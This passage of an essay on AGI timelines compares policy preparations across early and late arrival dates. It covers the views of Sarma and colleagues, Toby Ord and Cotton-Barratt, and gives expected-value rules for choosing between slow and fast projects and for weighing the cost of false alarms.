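| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful on any timeline | Now | Experts who can test AI systems, tracking of AI's abilities, forums for international coordination |
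| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability | Stronger protections for a model that could help design a pathogen |
| Research and competitiveness | Continuously | Research funding, training, computing infrastructure |
| Economic adjustment | When effects appear in jobs, wages or productivity | Retraining, better unemployment insurance |

The measures in the first row mostly involve people and institutions. They would still be useful if AGI came from something other than today's language models. Tracking has to be frequent, because a yearly review would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

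Even if security measures follow demonstrated capabilities, some preparation has to come first. Officials can find out that an unreleased model is dangerous only if they already have access to it and know how to test it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since building a testing programme too early is a much smaller mistake than missing a dangerous capability. They add that planners should check whether a new capability helps attackers in practice. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices who used AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than those who did not, even though AI had matched virologists on a written test.

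The third row is easier to dispute. Research programmes and data centres take years to produce benefits, so it would be wasteful to stop and restart them with every new forecast. But public money for AI infrastructure could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not agree that this spending should continue regardless of timelines.

The advice on economic policy assumes that disruption takes years to unfold. Even so, Sarma and colleagues want governments to build the capacity to help displaced workers before job losses appear.

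### Preparing too early or too late

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm will be obvious and people will know whom to blame. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have paid for experts and testing programmes earlier than necessary, but these will have been useful anyway. This difference seems to favour planning for the earliest plausible date.

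Sarma and colleagues also give the case against preparing early. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for a present one, and premature rules do harm that is hard to measure. The argument for early preparation also sets no limit on spending. By that argument, it would be worth $100 million to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 trillion (the figures are invented), and a planner can always think of another such danger.

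RAND and Toby Ord deal with the uncertain date by looking for measures that do reasonably well in every plausible future. That is a sensible place to start, but it can lead planners to reject a better option. Suppose an evaluation office would prevent $10 billion of damage no matter when AI arrives. An emergency plan with the same budget would prevent $60 billion if AI arrives within three years and nothing otherwise. If the chance of that is 20%, the emergency plan prevents $12 billion on average and is the better choice, even though it will probably never be needed. It remains the better choice as long as the chance is above one in six.

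### The warning against trip wires

Sarma and colleagues say officials should reconsider plans based on longer timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

However, they warn against using such signs as trip wires that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

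This history is weaker evidence against trip wires than it seems. Governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam, so the exam was not a trip wire. Their inaction could equally be a reason to commit to a response in advance.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research gives some support to both sides. For months, Anthropic and METR could not establish whether the company had doubled its pace of progress, so a law that halted training at that point would have led to a long dispute. But once Anthropic declared it had met the threshold, the requirement for a fuller outside review took effect. Automatic triggers therefore seem suitable for modest steps, such as a review or a report to the government, where a mistake does little harm. Officials should probably use their judgement before halting a company's training.

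### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Ord's first argument for a broad forecast is that well-informed people disagree. A planner who adopts a narrow range of dates has to assume that many equally capable experts are wrong, including some who know fields the planner doesn't. Ord's second argument is that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, gave an 80% interval in early 2026 that spanned more than 20 years.

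Past predictions give another reason for humility about AI timelines. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 such predictions, which found that experts' forecasts closely resembled both those of non-experts and past predictions that had failed.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years after March 2026, or roughly 2029 to 2126. This uncertainty does not justify a minister in choosing whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares a minister who does so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

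Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to put more effort into preparing for the early arrival of advanced AI than its probability alone would justify, because that is when society will be least prepared. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on an early date.

If transformative AI arrived late, it would also arrive in a very different world. By 2035, other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have made strict regulation popular. A plan built around the current president or leading company could be useless by then. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that starting a European alternative to American AI is pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project if it is ten years away.

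### What a slow project is worth

Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about existential risk. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, from planning it to waiting for readers to act on it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have if there were no deadline:

1 − 0.20 = 0.80

The same reasoning gives a rule for choosing between projects. If p is the chance that a slow project comes too late, it is still the better choice when it would do more than 1/(1 − p) times as much good as a fast one:

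| Chance that the slow project comes too late | How much better it must be than a project that pays off immediately |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord accepts that a five-year project might lose up to half its value. He argues that this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives. People may avoid such projects because they imagine how foolish they will feel if AI makes years of work pointless, but feeling foolish later would not mean they were wrong to choose the project.

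The 80% figure is a little high, because a book's influence continues after the fifth year. Suppose the influence is spread evenly over the following seven years, until Ord's median date, and the chance that AI has arrived rises steadily from 20% to 50%. The book then keeps about 65% of its value, so it still needs to be only about one and a half times as good as the fast project.

Some of the best slow projects grow over time. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it now has more than 10,000 members. Other projects need years of thought, such as finding ways for the United States and China to check that both are keeping an agreement to limit AI. Ord gives a precedent from the Cold War, when someone eventually thought of sawing bombers in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them.

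Ord wants individuals to specialise in particular timescales while governments and funders make sure that someone is preparing for each plausible one. For example, a researcher who can do something useful this year should carry on, and an official who is likely to run a ministry in ten years should not resign to do more immediate work.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

Ord points out that few people work on AI safety now compared with how many probably will later, which makes early work more valuable. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to estimate how much more. His model compares a little extra work on safety for AI that arrives early with the same amount of work for AI that arrives late:

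value of early-scenario work ÷ value of late-scenario work = (p<sub>early</sub> ÷ p<sub>late</sub>) × (n<sub>early</sub> ÷ n<sub>late</sub>) × (r<sub>late</sub> ÷ r<sub>early</sub>)

Here p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work people will have done on the problem by the time they need a solution.

The total amount of research matters because of diminishing returns. Nobody knows whether making AI safe will take 100 researcher-years or 100,000. Cotton-Barratt argues that when a problem's difficulty is this uncertain, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 would therefore help about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

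In an example with invented numbers, each doubling of research work adds ten percentage points to the chance of success. AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, after 100 researcher-years, and an 80% chance of arriving late, after 1,000.

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Gain from one more researcher-year, if this scenario happens | 0.144 points | 0.0144 points |
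| Expected gain | 0.029 points | 0.012 points |

The early scenario is a quarter as likely, but work on it is about 2.5 times as valuable. Researchers also have a better idea of what the near future will look like. If that makes today's work 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, the advantage rises to about 3.75 times.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counting the next 20 years as early and the following 50 as late. Multiplying the median estimates (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) gave a factor of about 3.3 in favour of early-scenario work.

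In a second model, research attracts more research. If someone increases the total work in a field by 1% today, the total stays 1% higher as the field grows. An extra year of work therefore helps more in the field where less work has been done so far, however large either field eventually becomes. The colleagues' median estimate was that people had done three times as much work for the late scenario, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On this model, late-scenario work is about one and a half times as valuable as early-scenario work.

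Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models, and concludes that neither kind of work is worth vastly more than the other. The inputs are very uncertain. Only five people estimated most of them, and the first model's result ranges from 0.12 to 153 depending on whether it uses everyone's lowest or highest figures.

Those colleagues thought AI by 2035 was much less likely than AI in the following 50 years. Ord's median is now 2038, so the first ratio should be much closer to one, which strengthens the case for work on early scenarios. But the model leaves out lead times, so it counts any relevant research as useful, even if nobody could finish and apply it before AI arrived. If "early" means next year, much of the research would be too late.

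### Researchers and funders

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as possible dates for the full automation of AI research. It estimates how much good a given effort would do if each date were correct, leaving aside how likely each date is.

The note estimates that, if AI does not take over, the future would be 30–50% better with a 2035 date than with a 2027 date, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize extreme power. Preventing an AI takeover is therefore more valuable in the 2035 case. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in that case would do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

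Experienced researchers who can start immediately might manage this. Funders are less likely to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year, which gives new organisations no time to hire and train people. The note therefore suggests that researchers working on takeover risk focus on the nearer end of the next two to ten years, and funders on the further end. Work on improving a future in which people keep control probably has the most effect if AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

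These estimates also depend on political judgements. The note rates the 2045 case below the 2035 case, mainly on the assumption that China and other authoritarian governments will have more influence by 2045. A reader who rejects that assumption should give more weight to late dates.

### Problems that later AI could solve

Some slow projects may be unnecessary because future AI could do them quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine when it makes sense to wait for AI to do such work. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI speeds up research so much that decades of progress take years or months. Many people who expect one think alignment is the only problem worth working on now, since aligned superintelligence could solve the rest.

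MacAskill and Moorhouse agree for some problems. If AI will soon be much better at finding new drugs, searching for them by hand today helps only until that AI arrives. But they describe several situations in which waiting would be a mistake:

- The problem comes first. A small group could use moderately advanced AI to seize a country. Superintelligence could not easily help the country's citizens afterwards, because the group would control it.
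- People set the pace. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and politicians need time to learn about a subject, however good their AI advisers are.
- The opportunity disappears. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the benefits of superintelligence to a 20% chance of getting everything. They could agree to share while neither knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

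People can also work to get useful AI sooner. Civil servants who handle sensitive material often can't easily use the best models, and changing the rules now would give them better advice when they have to decide quickly. Changing the rules is cheap and would help on any timeline.

Whether a problem can wait depends more on the order in which AI gains abilities than on the date. Some biosecurity work can wait if AI that can design a vaccine in days arrives before AI that can help novices make a virus, but not if the order is reversed. This is true whether both arrive in 2028 or 2048. People also can't leave all alignment work to later systems, because they would need some way to tell whether those systems' advice was trustworthy.

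### Broad forecasts and strong new evidence

Ord gave his median of 2038 in March and again in July 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A broad forecast should respond to evidence like this. The lower end of Ord's 80% interval implies a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years. If METR's findings were three times as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, the chance should rise to 25%; if they were ten times as likely, to about 53%. Even then, almost half of the probability is spread over later decades, so the forecast can move a long way and remain broad.

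Ord's argument from disagreement would weaken if most sceptics changed their minds. Some people have moved their dates much earlier, but others, such as Tadepalli, still do not expect superintelligence in 2027. A broad forecast therefore still seems right, with more weight on the next few years than Ord gave them in July.

Mowshowitz takes a similar view. He thinks it would be a clear mistake to call the chance of superintelligence in 2027 negligible, but worries that some people now expect it. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events take longer. A safety organisation that spent all its reserves in 2027 would fail the second test.

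### Preparing for the shortest timelines

Measures that are useful on any timeline are not enough if AI arrives very soon. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They respond that governments should start immediately and prioritize whatever they can do fastest.

This makes the label "useful on any timeline" misleading for some of the measures in the first row of their table. A testing agency that takes two years to staff would be ready for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027. Sarma and colleagues write that the difference between those two dates has "limited operational consequence". The difference may matter little when deciding whether to start work, but it affects which work to start. A government that thought AGI might arrive in 2027 could borrow experts from universities and negotiate access to the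 leading companies' models within weeks, while it recruited permanent staff.

Even quick measures might achieve little. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies build it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. Ord supports a moratorium on superintelligence. He prefers this to a pause because under a moratorium, development would resume only if society made a compelling case for it. But an international moratorium would take time to negotiate and verify, so on the shortest timelines it might come too late. Slower development by the companies, or emergency action by the governments that oversee them, could begin sooner.

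### The cost of a false alarm

Warnings about early dates can damage the credibility of the people who give them. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, because many news outlets reported its illustrative scenario as a firm prediction. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt similarly worried that if work on early AI became too prominent and the danger did not appear on schedule, it could be harder to win attention for the more likely later scenario.

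A forecaster who gives many warnings, each with a 20% chance of coming true, should expect about four in five to be followed by nothing, even if the forecasts are perfect. Let B be the benefit of a warning that comes true and C the loss of credibility from one that doesn't. The warning is worth giving if:

0.2 × B > 0.8 × C

So the benefit must be more than four times the loss. It probably is for a catastrophe that people could prevent, but neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt measures the loss, which could grow if each false alarm makes the next warning less effective.

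Forecasters can reduce the loss by giving probabilities instead of a single year. Governments can reduce it by choosing precautions that are useful even without further AI progress, such as DNA screening, so that a warning looks less foolish if progress stalls.

Lifland and colleagues now say that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, a much firmer claim than the original scenario made. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If their warning helps cause such a slowdown and no superhuman AI researcher arrives that year, critics may call the warning a false alarm even though it worked.

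False reassurance also does harm, and recently it has been the more common mistake. Todd found that most forecasts over the previous 18 months had underestimated AI progress. An official told in early 2025 that AI would not match expert virologists until after 2030 had as much reason to lose trust in forecasters as someone who prepares for 2027 and sees nothing happen. But people seldom remember who told them not to worry, so forecasters who care about their reputations may be tempted to give later dates than they expect.

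### Whether to keep debating timelines

Arguing about dates may seem like a waste of time if the best plans work on many timelines. Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to spend less time following daily AI news. Public forecasts can also affect the date itself, since a confident early forecast attracts money and talent that may speed up development.

Sarma and colleagues still want better forecasting, mainly to help governments notice when a plan needs to change. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show what difference a decision would make. For example, a finance ministry can do little with a 20% chance of AGI by 2031, but it could do more with two conditional forecasts, one assuming it funds a testing agency this year and one assuming it doesn't.

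Under the rule for slow projects, the debate matters more for some projects than for others. If a five-year project would do twice as much good as the best fast alternative, it is the better choice as long as the chance of being too late is below 50%. The decision should change if news raises that chance from 40% to 60%, but not if it raises it from 20% to 30%. A project that would do ten times as much good remains the better choice until the chance reaches 90%, so the people running it can ignore most new forecasts.
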